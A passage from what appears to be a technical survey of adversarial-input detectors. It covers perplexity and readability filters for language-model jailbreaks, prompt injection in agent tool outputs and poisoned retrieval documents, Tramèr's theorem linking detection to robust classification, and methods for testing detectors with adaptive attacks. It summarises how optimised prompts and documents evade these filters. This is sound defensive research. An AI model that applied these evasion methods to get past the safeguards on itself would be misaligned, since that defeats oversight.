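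| Windowed, Llama 2's own perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10^17 |

The prompts the search found for the last row also passed the whole-text filter every time. Using the model's own perplexity instead of pair counts gave the defender no extra protection, though the attack took about 4.5 times as much computation because the search had to run the model to check each candidate. On a processor that sustains 10^14 operations a second, the three rows correspond to about 6, 9 and 39 minutes.

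Boreiko and colleagues call this security by obscurity, while Jain and colleagues had argued that computation is the main limit on attackers of language models. These figures favour Boreiko and colleagues' view. A 39-minute wait would hardly stop someone who needs one working prompt, although the delay might matter to someone who needs thousands.

A stricter filter gives more protection. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, random search had difficulty exceeding 25% success on Llama 2 7B. Jain and colleagues' filters flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts, making them far stricter than a filter that flags 0.1%. This suggests that the 2023 result was not entirely due to weak search programs. Few services could accept so many false alarms.

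Even the lenient threshold depends on which text counts as ordinary. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests into twelve languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals but 69% of the Finnish translations, 52% of the Polish and 29% of the German.

They relate this to how complicated a language's word forms are, but that does not explain why the filter rejected only 1% of the Russian translations. The writing system fits the results better. The filter rejected between 17% and 69% of the translations in each of the eight languages written in the Latin alphabet, but at most 1% in Russian, Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The tokeniser may split Finnish words into pieces that also occur in English but seldom next to each other, while the pieces of other scripts occur mostly together.

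### Fluent but unreadable

Perplexity measures how predictable each token is from the tokens before it, not whether the text makes sense. A meaningless text can have low perplexity if each phrase plausibly follows the last. Constant repetition also produces very low perplexity, since the model soon assigns a high probability to the repeated phrase.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, tested whether a defender could use this difference. Their readability filter uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate a text from 0 to 5. They compared it with an ordinary perplexity filter on two kinds of adversarial text. The first came from an existing method that looks for fluent text that serves the attacker's purpose. The second came from their own method, which also rewards readability, as judged by a language model other than GPT-4o.

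They set each filter to catch 80% of the adversarial texts and measured how many legitimate texts it then flagged by mistake:

| Purpose of the text | What the search rewarded besides that purpose | Perplexity filter | Readability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a misleading document | Fluency | 13.3% | 0% |
| Planting a misleading document | Fluency and readability | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Jailbreaking a model | Fluency | 99% | 5% |
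| Jailbreaking a model | Fluency and readability | 99% | 25% |
| Getting past a safety filter | Fluency | 100% | 0% |
| Getting past a safety filter | Fluency and readability | 100% | 20% |

The readability filter caught texts optimized only for fluency, including prompts that the perplexity filter was useless against, and raised few false alarms. The readability filter became much less effective when the attack also optimized for readability. The perplexity filter then worked better on planted documents, but it still wrongly rejected one in six legitimate documents, which is far too many.

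The 99% figures also show that the jailbreak prompts were unusually fluent. Only 1% of legitimate prompts had perplexity below the threshold, but 20% of the jailbreak prompts did. A defender who also flagged very low perplexity could therefore have caught at least a fifth of the jailbreak prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate ones. An attacker who knew about this lower limit could aim for the middle of the natural range, as attackers of image detectors do.

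The comparison depends on GPT-4o being a reasonable judge of readability. Three student volunteers rated texts on the same scale and gave higher scores than GPT-4o, but ranked the texts similarly. Texts with the lowest scores on the attack's own readability measure averaged 1.6 from the students and 0.3 from GPT-4o, and those with the highest averaged 4.2 from the students and 3.6 from GPT-4o.

### Text that needs no repair

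In the attacks on images, the attacker adds a perturbation that disturbs the image's natural statistics and then tries to restore them. An attacker who uses a language model to write the adversarial text can skip the restoration, because the model's output is fluent from the start.

This matters most for retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model to answer from. Anyone who can add a document to the collection may be able to influence the answer. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, studied documents that lead the model to give vague, useless answers. A language model writes and revises these documents, and the procedure includes no explicit limit on perplexity.

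The perplexity of the adversarial documents was compared with that of the genuine passages that the system retrieved. On general-knowledge questions, the AUC was 0.548, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was 0.760 on questions that require combining several facts, but any practical threshold produced many false alarms. On financial questions, the AUC was 0.197, so the adversarial documents were usually more fluent than the genuine ones.

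This reversal is to be expected, because language models tend to produce words to which other language models assign high probability. *Detecting the Machine*, a 2026 benchmark of detectors for AI-written text, found that the median perplexity of model-written answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human answers.

A defender could flag text that is too fluent. This would raise the AUC to 0.803 on the financial questions but lower it to 0.452 on the general-knowledge questions, so the defender would need to know in advance whether to flag low or high perplexity. A filter against fluent text would also flag harmless documents written with a language model's help.

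*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) assumed the opposite, that model-written text has a higher perplexity than human text. Its test of planted documents found an AUC of 0.53 for documents written by GPT-4o and 0.68 for those written by a Llama model. Catching 80% of the Llama-written documents meant flagging 60% of the clean ones. In describing the test, the paper names a tokeniser but not the language model that computed the probabilities, so these figures are hard to compare with others.

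### Recent tests by defenders

How well a perplexity filter works can depend more on the documents around an attack than on the attack. Kumar and Sahaym applied the same procedure to four document collections. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and set each threshold to flag about 1% of clean documents.

| Collection | Share of planted documents missed | False positive rate |
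|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 100% | 0.5% |
| Financial reports | 100% | 0.5% |
| Legal contracts | 55% | 0% |
| Medical abstracts | 6% | 0% |

On the general-knowledge collection, the filter had an AUC of 0.773 but missed every planted document. If it had allowed 5% false positives, it would still have missed 81% of them.

Kumar and Sahaym attribute the difference between the medical and general-knowledge results to who wrote the planted documents. They generated the medical ones themselves from a published template, while the general-knowledge ones came from the researchers who designed the attack. But they also generated the financial documents from a template, and the filter missed all of those. The clean documents probably matter too. Financial reports are full of figures that a language model can't predict, which raises the filter's threshold and lets planted documents with higher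 perplexity pass.

Some attacks pass a perplexity filter without being adapted to it. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, all in ordinary prose, and ran them against six open models with five filter thresholds. Across the 3,000 records, the perplexity detector never flagged a prompt, and 346 records were successful jailbreaks. The evidence is narrower than 3,000 records suggests, because they reuse the same 100 prompts, but the result is consistent with the original filter designers' warning that it fails on prompts written by people.

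In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences for AI agents, which use tools such as email on a person's behalf. The attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns, such as a product review. A perplexity filter on this text necessarily caught none of the original attacks, because Zhan and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest perplexity among those attacks.

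The filter caught 1% of the attacks that added text optimised to be both fluent and effective, and these attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of two agents. Without any defence, the original attacks had succeeded 56% of the time against one agent and 9% against the other. Against the second agent, the attacker gained far more from the optimised text than they lost to the filter. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, but Zhan and colleagues did not measure how many harmless tool outputs it would have flagged.

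Designers of newer defences tend to treat perplexity as a check for one kind of attack. *SoK* (2025), a survey of safeguards for language models, describes perplexity filters as an early method that works only on unreadable suffixes. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) likewise found in tests that perplexity exposed planted documents made by gradient search but not readable ones.

*SCI-Defense* (2026) protects systems that use a language model to rank search results. It combines a windowed perplexity filter with two other checks, one that uses a language model to look for manipulative persuasion and one that looks for descriptions stuffed with search terms or false ratings. The perplexity filter is included to catch gibberish strings, which contain no persuasion for the persuasion check to find. The filter takes very little compute, and an attacker who evades it by writing fluent persuasion produces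 the kind of text that the persuasion check is designed to detect.

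## What a reliable detector would imply for classification

Many detectors looked strong until someone found the right attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a theorem that helps to judge a detector before anyone finds that attack. If a detector withstands every perturbation up to a distance ε, it can be turned into a classifier that gives the right label despite any perturbation up to ε/2. The proof shows exactly how to build this classifier, though it would be far too slow to use. Anyone who claims strong detection is therefore also claiming that strong classification is possible, and researchers know much more about how well classifiers can do.

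### Counting errors with and without rejection

The theorem treats a classifier and its statistical test as one system f, which either labels an input or rejects it. Let x be a natural input with the correct label y. For a system that cannot reject, the robust risk is the chance that some allowed perturbation causes an error:

R(ε) = P( f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε )

If the system can reject inputs, the robust risk with detection is

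R_det(ε) = P( f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is a wrong label for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε )

Rejecting an altered input does not count as an error here, but rejecting the natural input x does, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would have a perfect score. Robust accuracy is one minus the risk, with or without detection.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose that a detector has a low robust risk at distance ε. The new classifier handles an input x′ as follows:

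1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts x′, output the label it gives.
2. If it rejects x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts. Call this input z and output the detector's label for z.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on a natural input x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x′. If the detector accepts x′, the label given to x′ must be correct, because x′ is within ε of x.

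If the detector rejects x′, the search cannot come up empty. The original x lies within ε/2 of x′, and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other input z first, but the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, limits how far z can be from x:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector gives the correct label to every input that it accepts within ε of x, so the label of z is correct too.

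The new classifier is therefore right wherever the detector is robust, and its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. It also loses no accuracy on natural inputs, since it keeps every label that the detector gives them.

A number line shows why the distance has to be halved. Let x be at 0 and ε be 8. If the attacker moves the input to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, where any label the detector gives is correct. If the attacker moves it to 5, a search wide enough to include 0 also reaches 10, but the detector's guarantee ends at 8.

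Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. One or two flipped bits always produce an invalid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 becomes 000. Natural inputs correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's perturbation to the errors.

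The search makes the classifier impractical. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, so there are up to about 10^2,931 images to check. A gradient search would be faster, but it could miss the inputs the detector accepts.

The theorem also extends known limits on classifiers to detectors. If no classifier for some task can have a robust risk below β at distance ε, then no detector with the same accuracy on natural inputs can have a robust risk below β at distance 2ε. (Tramèr gives the detector's distance as ε/2 in one such example, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Limits that concern only computing time do not carry over, because the construction ignores it.

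### The converse and its price

Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects x′ if the classifier labels any input within ε/2 of x′ differently from x′, and otherwise outputs the classifier's label for x′.

Suppose this detector accepts an x′ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label. Then the classifier gives the same wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x′, including the midpoint between x and x′. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust within that distance of x.

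Tramèr states the converse for any distance metric, but the proof requires a point halfway between two inputs, which does not always exist. For example, if distance is the number of pixels changed, two images that differ in three pixels have no image within 1.5 of both.

In the converse, unlike in the original theorem, the detector's accuracy on natural inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects every natural input within ε/2 of a decision boundary.

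In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method produced CIFAR-10 classifiers with a robust accuracy of 62% at 4/255 and 42% at 8/255. By the converse, the network trained for 4/255 would give a detector with about 62% robust accuracy at 8/255, which is 20 percentage points higher than the classifier trained for 8/255. But the detector would label only about 62% of natural images correctly, compared with 80% for that classifier.

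### Checking fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. Most of their designers had not reported a robust risk, so Tramèr bounded it with a sum:

robust risk ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on natural inputs

The sum can count one image more than once, so the designers' results may imply even higher robust accuracy than the table shows.

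| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
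| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019 had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at ε = 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at ε = 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Either the designers had made a breakthrough in classification that they did not mention, or a better attack would defeat their detector. Tramèr considers the second explanation more likely, especially since many of these detectors apply simple statistical tests to a network's features, and similarly simple ideas have failed to produce robust classifiers.

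Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best known, though the margin was sometimes small. One ImageNet detector implied a robust accuracy of 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier. Most of the detectors had been tested by their designers only against attacks that ignored the detector.

Raghuram and colleagues (2021) used adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. On MNIST, they reported that their detector missed at most 5% of attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9, at a false positive rate of up to 20%. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which the detector would accept at least 80% of the time.

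Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector's claims are correct. The noise test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two detectors whose claims looked plausible, but later attacks reduced its detection rate to zero.

The best classifiers have improved since Tramèr's comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 robust models from the public ranking RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 93.6% accuracy on natural images. Lee and colleagues' 2018 claim would still be a record, since it implies 81% robust accuracy at the larger budget of 10/255.

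The same calculation casts doubt on RADAR, the detector that Lapid and colleagues trained on orthogonal attacks. On CIFAR-10, an average of 1% of attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255 succeeded, with a 5% false positive rate. If RADAR's classifiers mislabel about 7% of natural images, the three figures add up to a risk of 13%. That implies a classifier with 87% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost 12 points above the record. Replacing the 1% average with 17%, the attack's highest success rate at any budget, would lower the implied accuracy to 71%, which is below the record.

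### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof, for each input it covers, that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. Its results therefore cannot be undone by a stronger attack. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified detector tested at twice the L∞ budget:

| Classifier's budget | Classifier's robust accuracy | Detector's budget | Detector's robust accuracy |
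|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |

The figures agree closely with the factor of two in the theorem, and the detector runs efficiently. The agreement is suggestive, but the comparison covers only two systems. Tramèr also notes that the theorem is less informative for certified defences, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification. A program with enough time could certify any classifier by checking every image within the budget.

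### Does extra computation buy robustness?

The check on the 14 detectors assumes that unlimited computing time does little to make classifiers robust, which Tramèr does not prove. If computing time helps a great deal, a very robust but impossibly slow classifier is not surprising, and a detector can be as good as its designers say without implying anything remarkable about practical classifiers.

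Tramèr's main reason for accepting the premise is that a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks against itself, can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but this robustness does not carry over fully to new images. The constructed classifier also does its extra computation only after training, when it receives an input, so it cannot use that computation to learn a better model.

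*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine defences that do extra computation on each input. Some alter the image to remove a possible perturbation before classifying it, which is similar to Tramèr's search but takes less computation. The defences took between 2 and 518 times as long as the underlying networks, and none was significantly better than the best ordinary robust classifiers. Four made an already robust network less robust. The slowest raised robust accuracy from zero to only 3.7%, although its designers had reported 51%.

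This supports the premise for image classifiers, but 518 times the usual computation is negligible compared with a search through 10^2,931 images. Several ways of using extra time failed in the experiments, but others might work.

An experiment on language models provides some evidence against the premise. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI reasoning models think for longer before answering. In many cases, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation, without any adversarial training.

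In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that more reasoning can make smaller open models more robust, but found that it made them less robust when the intermediate steps were exposed. The benefit was also small for altered images. According to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, the success rate of Zaremba and colleagues' attacks on a model that reads images fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

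McDonald and colleagues think that extra computation helps only if a model is already somewhat robust. They added an instruction to ignore the text in an image, then let an attacker optimise the image to make the model repeat that text. For the model with the most adversarial training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, so the attack was much further from succeeding. The instruction did not protect a model without such training.

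*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that extra computation can help a defender. It constructs a generative task, one with many acceptable answers to each input. Under several cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does further computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that would defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The task is highly artificial, and the result does not cover classification. An earlier version of the work, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), proved that defending by detection and defending by giving correct answers are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks.

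Tramèr's premise therefore looks sound for small changes to images, which is the setting of all 14 detectors. It would be a poor reason to doubt a detector of attacks on a language model that reasons before it answers.

### Patches, prompts and batches

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which some natural measures of an attack's size do not satisfy. Tramèr gives the example of patch attacks, in which an attacker may replace one block of pixels, say 5 by 5, anywhere in an image. Changing a block in the top left corner and changing one in the bottom right corner are each allowed, but together the changes do not fit in one block. A detector that withstands any one patch may still fail on images with two, so the search could find an accepted image with a wrong label.

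Jailbreak prompts and malware do not fit the theorem either, because they have no natural perturbation budget to halve.

The theorem also requires the detector to judge each input separately, so it does not cover tests that give one verdict on a whole batch. Gluch and colleagues note that, for a related reason, Tramèr's theorem does not apply to their definition of detection, which requires only that a detector flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

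One can adapt the proof by treating a batch as one large input. The detector would then have to accept only batches that contain few errors, however the attacker composed them. The batch tests described earlier fall well short of this requirement, because an attacker can hide a few adversarial inputs among many natural ones.

### What rejection can still add

The theorem allows for useful detectors, because handling twice the perturbation is a real gain. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) built a practical version of the converse. Their system uses projected gradient descent to search for a differently labelled image close to the input, and rejects the input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, it reached 57% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 under a set of adaptive attacks, compared with 50% for the same type of classifier when it rejected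 low-confidence inputs. By the theorem, 57% at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is well within what classifiers can already do.

Chen and colleagues chose a radius of 0.0055 so that the system would reject only about 5% of the natural images it classified correctly. The full radius of ε/2, about 0.016, would have made it reject too many.

A defender who can study all the test inputs before classifying them may do better. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the unlabelled test images as well as the training set, then rejected images near its decision boundary. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.9% at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 51.6% without rejection.

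Palumbo and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their result is below 79%, which they call a theoretical upper bound. That figure was the accuracy of the best known classifier at 4/255, and better classifiers can raise it. Tramèr's theorem also assumes a fixed detector, while theirs changes with the test images.

The theorem also does not estimate how much time or computation an attack requires. Robust risk counts an input as lost if even one perturbation would succeed, no matter how hard that perturbation is to find, so a detector with a high robust risk might still make each attack slow or computationally demanding.

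Chen and colleagues argue that the usual definition makes detectors look better than they are, because it counts the rejection of any altered input as a success. In their tests, an earlier MNIST detector had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection at an L∞ budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from answering could almost always do so.

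If the system must classify small perturbations correctly and may reject only larger ones, the benefit of rejection shrinks. Chen and colleagues proved a more general form of the converse, for two labels, in which the system may reject only perturbations larger than αε. With the best choice of rejection radius, their bound requires a classifier that is robust at

(1 + α) · ε/2

When α is zero, this equals Tramèr's ε/2. If the system has to classify every perturbation of size up to ε/2, the underlying classifier must be robust at 3ε/4, so rejection extends the robust radius by only a third.

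## How defenders test detectors against informed attackers

A detector that stops five known attacks may still fail against a sixth. A test can therefore refute a claim that a detector is secure against attacks within a given budget, but cannot prove it. Failing to refute the claim is evidence for it only if the tester seriously tried to break the detector.

Testers should also combine attacks input by input, as an attacker would. If three attacks each succeed on a different 20% of images, each looks fairly harmless on its own, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 60%.

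Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study with five recommendations for people who propose a detector:

- Test it with the strongest attacks known.
- Show that attacks aimed at the detector itself fail.
- Report the false positive rate along with the detection rate.
- Use other images besides MNIST digits.
- Release the source code.

They admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they had examined followed none of it. They could not get the code for seven of the ten defences, even by asking, and had to rebuild those defences themselves.

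According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and defeated all of them using only known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be tailored to a particular defence.

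### Success at a fixed false positive rate

The most useful single figure comes from a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a tolerable false positive rate α, such as 5%, and set the threshold τ to match.
2. For each starting input x, let the attacker search the whole budget for an x′.
3. Count a success only if the model errs on x′ as intended and s(x′) ≤ τ.

The attack success rate at α is the number of successes divided by the number of starting inputs. Some papers instead report a bypass rate, which divides the same number by the number of inputs that fool the classifier. If 60% of attempts fool the classifier and half of those pass the detector, the bypass rate is 50% but the success rate is 30%.

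Accuracy cannot replace true and false positive rates. On a test set that is half natural and half adversarial, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch 20% of attacks with no false positives, which could be useful, or it might catch every attack but flag 80% of natural inputs.

A detector can also detect poorly despite a respectable AUC, like the jailbreak detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. The table shows Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results for their verifier, a second network that checks a classifier's answers.

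| Images and attack | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞ attack | 0.808 | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| SVHN, L2 attack | 0.715 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10, L2 attack | 0.879 | 47.2% | 62.0% |

The AUC falls by less than a tenth between the first two rows, while detection at 5% false positives falls by a factor of 17. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would have caught about 5% of the L2 attacks, roughly twice as many as the verifier did. If every adversarial image scored just above 72% of natural images, the AUC would be 0.72, but a threshold at the 95th percentile of natural images would catch no adversarial ones.

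### Taking a defence apart

One of the thirteen defences was a generative classifier with a detector attached. For each possible label, an encoder turns the image and the label into ten random lists of numbers. From each list, one decoder rebuilds the image and another rebuilds the label. The classifier computes the label's logit from four scores that measure the quality of the two reconstructions and the probability of the list. The detector rejects the image if the resulting class probabilities are unusual for training images with the predicted label.

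Tramèr and colleagues noticed that, in the designers' own results, accuracy stayed above zero even under attacks that could change every MNIST pixel by half its full range. An attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same grey square, so the attacks were evidently failing to find adversarial inputs that had to exist.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one of the four scores mattered most, and that slight changes to an attack on the classifier would fool the detector too. Running the standard attack for longer, with more random samples, did not help. But when they tried a few thousand random perturbations per image, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%.

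The classifier's scores varied so much from run to run that it mislabelled the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit one image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake. At 5% per attempt, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of an error, though the detector would still have to accept the image. Drawing more random samples for each image reduces the problem but slows every classification.

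Tramèr and colleagues' general advice is to start simple and find out why an attack fails. An attacker should treat the whole defence, including any preprocessing, as one function where possible, but concentrate on a single component if it decides the outcome. The attack's objective should also be consistent, meaning that a better value always gives a better attack. Ordinary attacks on the noise test of Roth and colleagues lacked this property, because making the classifier more confident in the wrong label made them easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues had seen no clear warning sign in that test's original evaluation, partly because it reported little besides detection rates.

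### How a test comes out too favourable

The oldest problem with these tests is a weak base attack. The detector that reads a classifier's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of their own attacks and flagged 28% of natural images. Another defence passed each image through a chain of simple classifiers, any of which could reject it. The first classifier in the chain had caught 80% of the images from an older attack with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner retrained the chain to catch their stronger attack, it rejected 92% of natural MNIST digits. A tester can check for this problem by first running the attack with the detector switched off. An attack that doesn't fool an ordinary classifier almost every time is too weak to test a detector.

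An attack that could beat the detector may fail because its penalty for being detected is badly weighted, so the tester should try a wide range of weights. With a weight of zero, the attack should fool the classifier as often as an ordinary attack does. With a very large weight, it should produce inputs that the detector accepts, whatever label the classifier gives them. If either check fails, the tester can learn little about the detector from the weights in between. For text, dropping the penalty and discarding flagged candidates worked far better than using the penalty at any weight tried.

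An attack that runs for too few steps stops before its search is finished, as the five-step attack on USAD did. Defenders can fix this by doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and by restarting the attack from several random points. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack often lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10% or more.

Some defences have no usable gradient. One of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues tested keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps whenever the set of kept values changes. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 50% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues ran the standard attack for 400 steps instead of 40, and it still did not make reliable progress. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted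 copies of the image at each step, which reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. Testers can also detect a broken gradient attack by checking whether an attack that uses only the model's outputs beats it.

Almost any defence looks better when the attacker knows less about it. Evaluators often limit this knowledge by building the attack on a separately trained copy and sending the results to the real system. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robustness or less. To avoid this problem, evaluators can give the attacker everything except the random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input, and let the attacker average over those.

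Some perturbation budgets are so large that a claim of robustness to them cannot be true. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to 128 levels out of 255, they can make all the images identical, so no classifier can label them all correctly. For smaller budgets, Tramèr's theorem allows a similar check by converting a claim about a detector into one about a classifier.

Several of these checks extend the one that RADAR's results failed. They require attacks to succeed at least as often when the tester allows a larger budget, more steps or more knowledge.

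Four recent defences show how common these checks have become. All the figures come from the defences' designers, not from outside retests.

### RemedyGS: an attacker who ignores the detector

*RemedyGS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) protects services that turn photographs into 3D scenes. The software represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, called Gaussians, and adds more blobs where the photographs show fine detail. An attacker can roughen the photographs to sharply increase the number of blobs, and with it memory use and computing time. The defence uses a small neural network to detect roughened photographs and a second network, the purifier, to restore them.

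The adaptive attacker in their test maximises

S_TV(V′) + β · I(V; V′)

where V is the set of clean photographs and V′ the altered set. S_TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it measures roughness. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the altered photographs reveal about the clean ones. The researchers reasoned that an attacker who knows about the defence will try to keep the photographs close to the clean distribution. They tried weights β of 1, 5 and 20 on two synthetic scenes, a chair and a fig plant, and gave no perturbation budget for this test.

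| Chair scene | Gaussians without the defence | Gaussians with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 495,000 | – |
| Ordinary attack | 942,000 | 491,000 |
| Adaptive attack, β = 1 | 901,000 | 485,000 |
| Adaptive attack, β = 5 | 932,000 | 492,000 |
| Adaptive attack, β = 20 | 931,000 | 492,000 |

The defence removes nearly all the extra cost in every row. But the attacker's objective includes neither the detector's score nor the purifier's output, so although the attacker knows that a defence exists, the attack doesn't exploit how it works. Mutual information is also a poor measure of how natural an image looks, because a photographic negative preserves all the information in the original but looks nothing like an ordinary photograph.

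It is also doubtful that the term forced the attacker to give up damage for stealth, because the number of Gaussians rises slightly as β grows, when it should fall. S_TV is a sum over every pixel of every photograph, so even a weight of 20 may be too small to matter. The fig plant is also a weak test, because the ordinary attack raised its number of Gaussians by only 8%.

Li and colleagues do not report how many of the adaptive photographs the detector flagged. For ordinary attacks, they report accuracies of 94.0% to 99.4% on three collections but give no separate false positive rate. If a test set was half clean and half altered, a detector with 94% accuracy could have a false positive rate anywhere from zero to 12%.

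The paper also tests the detector at budgets of 50, 100 and 150 levels out of 255, where accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.6%, and describes this as robustness to attacks of different strengths. However, larger changes are easier to see, and an attacker with a large budget does not have to use all of it. A harder test for the detector is therefore the smallest change that still does enough damage to be useful to the attacker.

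Li and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to try any adaptive attack on this kind of system. A few misses do little harm to the defence. When they let 10% of the altered photographs in a scene through, the cost stayed close to that of clean photographs. But an attack on the detector itself would aim to get most of the photographs through. The detector and the purifier are both ordinary differentiable networks, and separate detection networks were the least effective defences that Carlini and Wagner tested.

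### GeoDetect: reference images the attacker has not seen

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, defend models that connect images with text, such as CLIP. These models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers placed near the embeddings of matching captions. GeoDetect measures how an image's embedding lies relative to a random batch of clean ones. One version takes the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. Another estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances r_1, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

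LID = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σ ln( r_j / r_max ) )

where r_max is the largest of those distances. The estimate is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away.

A theorem supports GeoDetect by showing that adversarial embeddings lie further, on average, from random clean embeddings than other clean embeddings do. The proof assumes that an attack moves the embedding well away from the region that natural images occupy. This is reasonable for an attacker who tries to disturb the embedding as much as possible, but an attacker who knows about GeoDetect has good reason to avoid moving it that far.

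The adaptive attacker knows the model, the type of detector and the score, and maximises the ordinary attack objective minus 0.1 times the score. The budget is 8/255 and the image attacks take ten steps. The attack and the detector use non-overlapping batches of clean images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that this stops the attacker from exploiting the quirks of one batch and avoids misleading gradients. The table gives the AUC on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, for attacks that alter only the image.

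| Model | Neighbour distance, ordinary attack | Neighbour distance, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, transformer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

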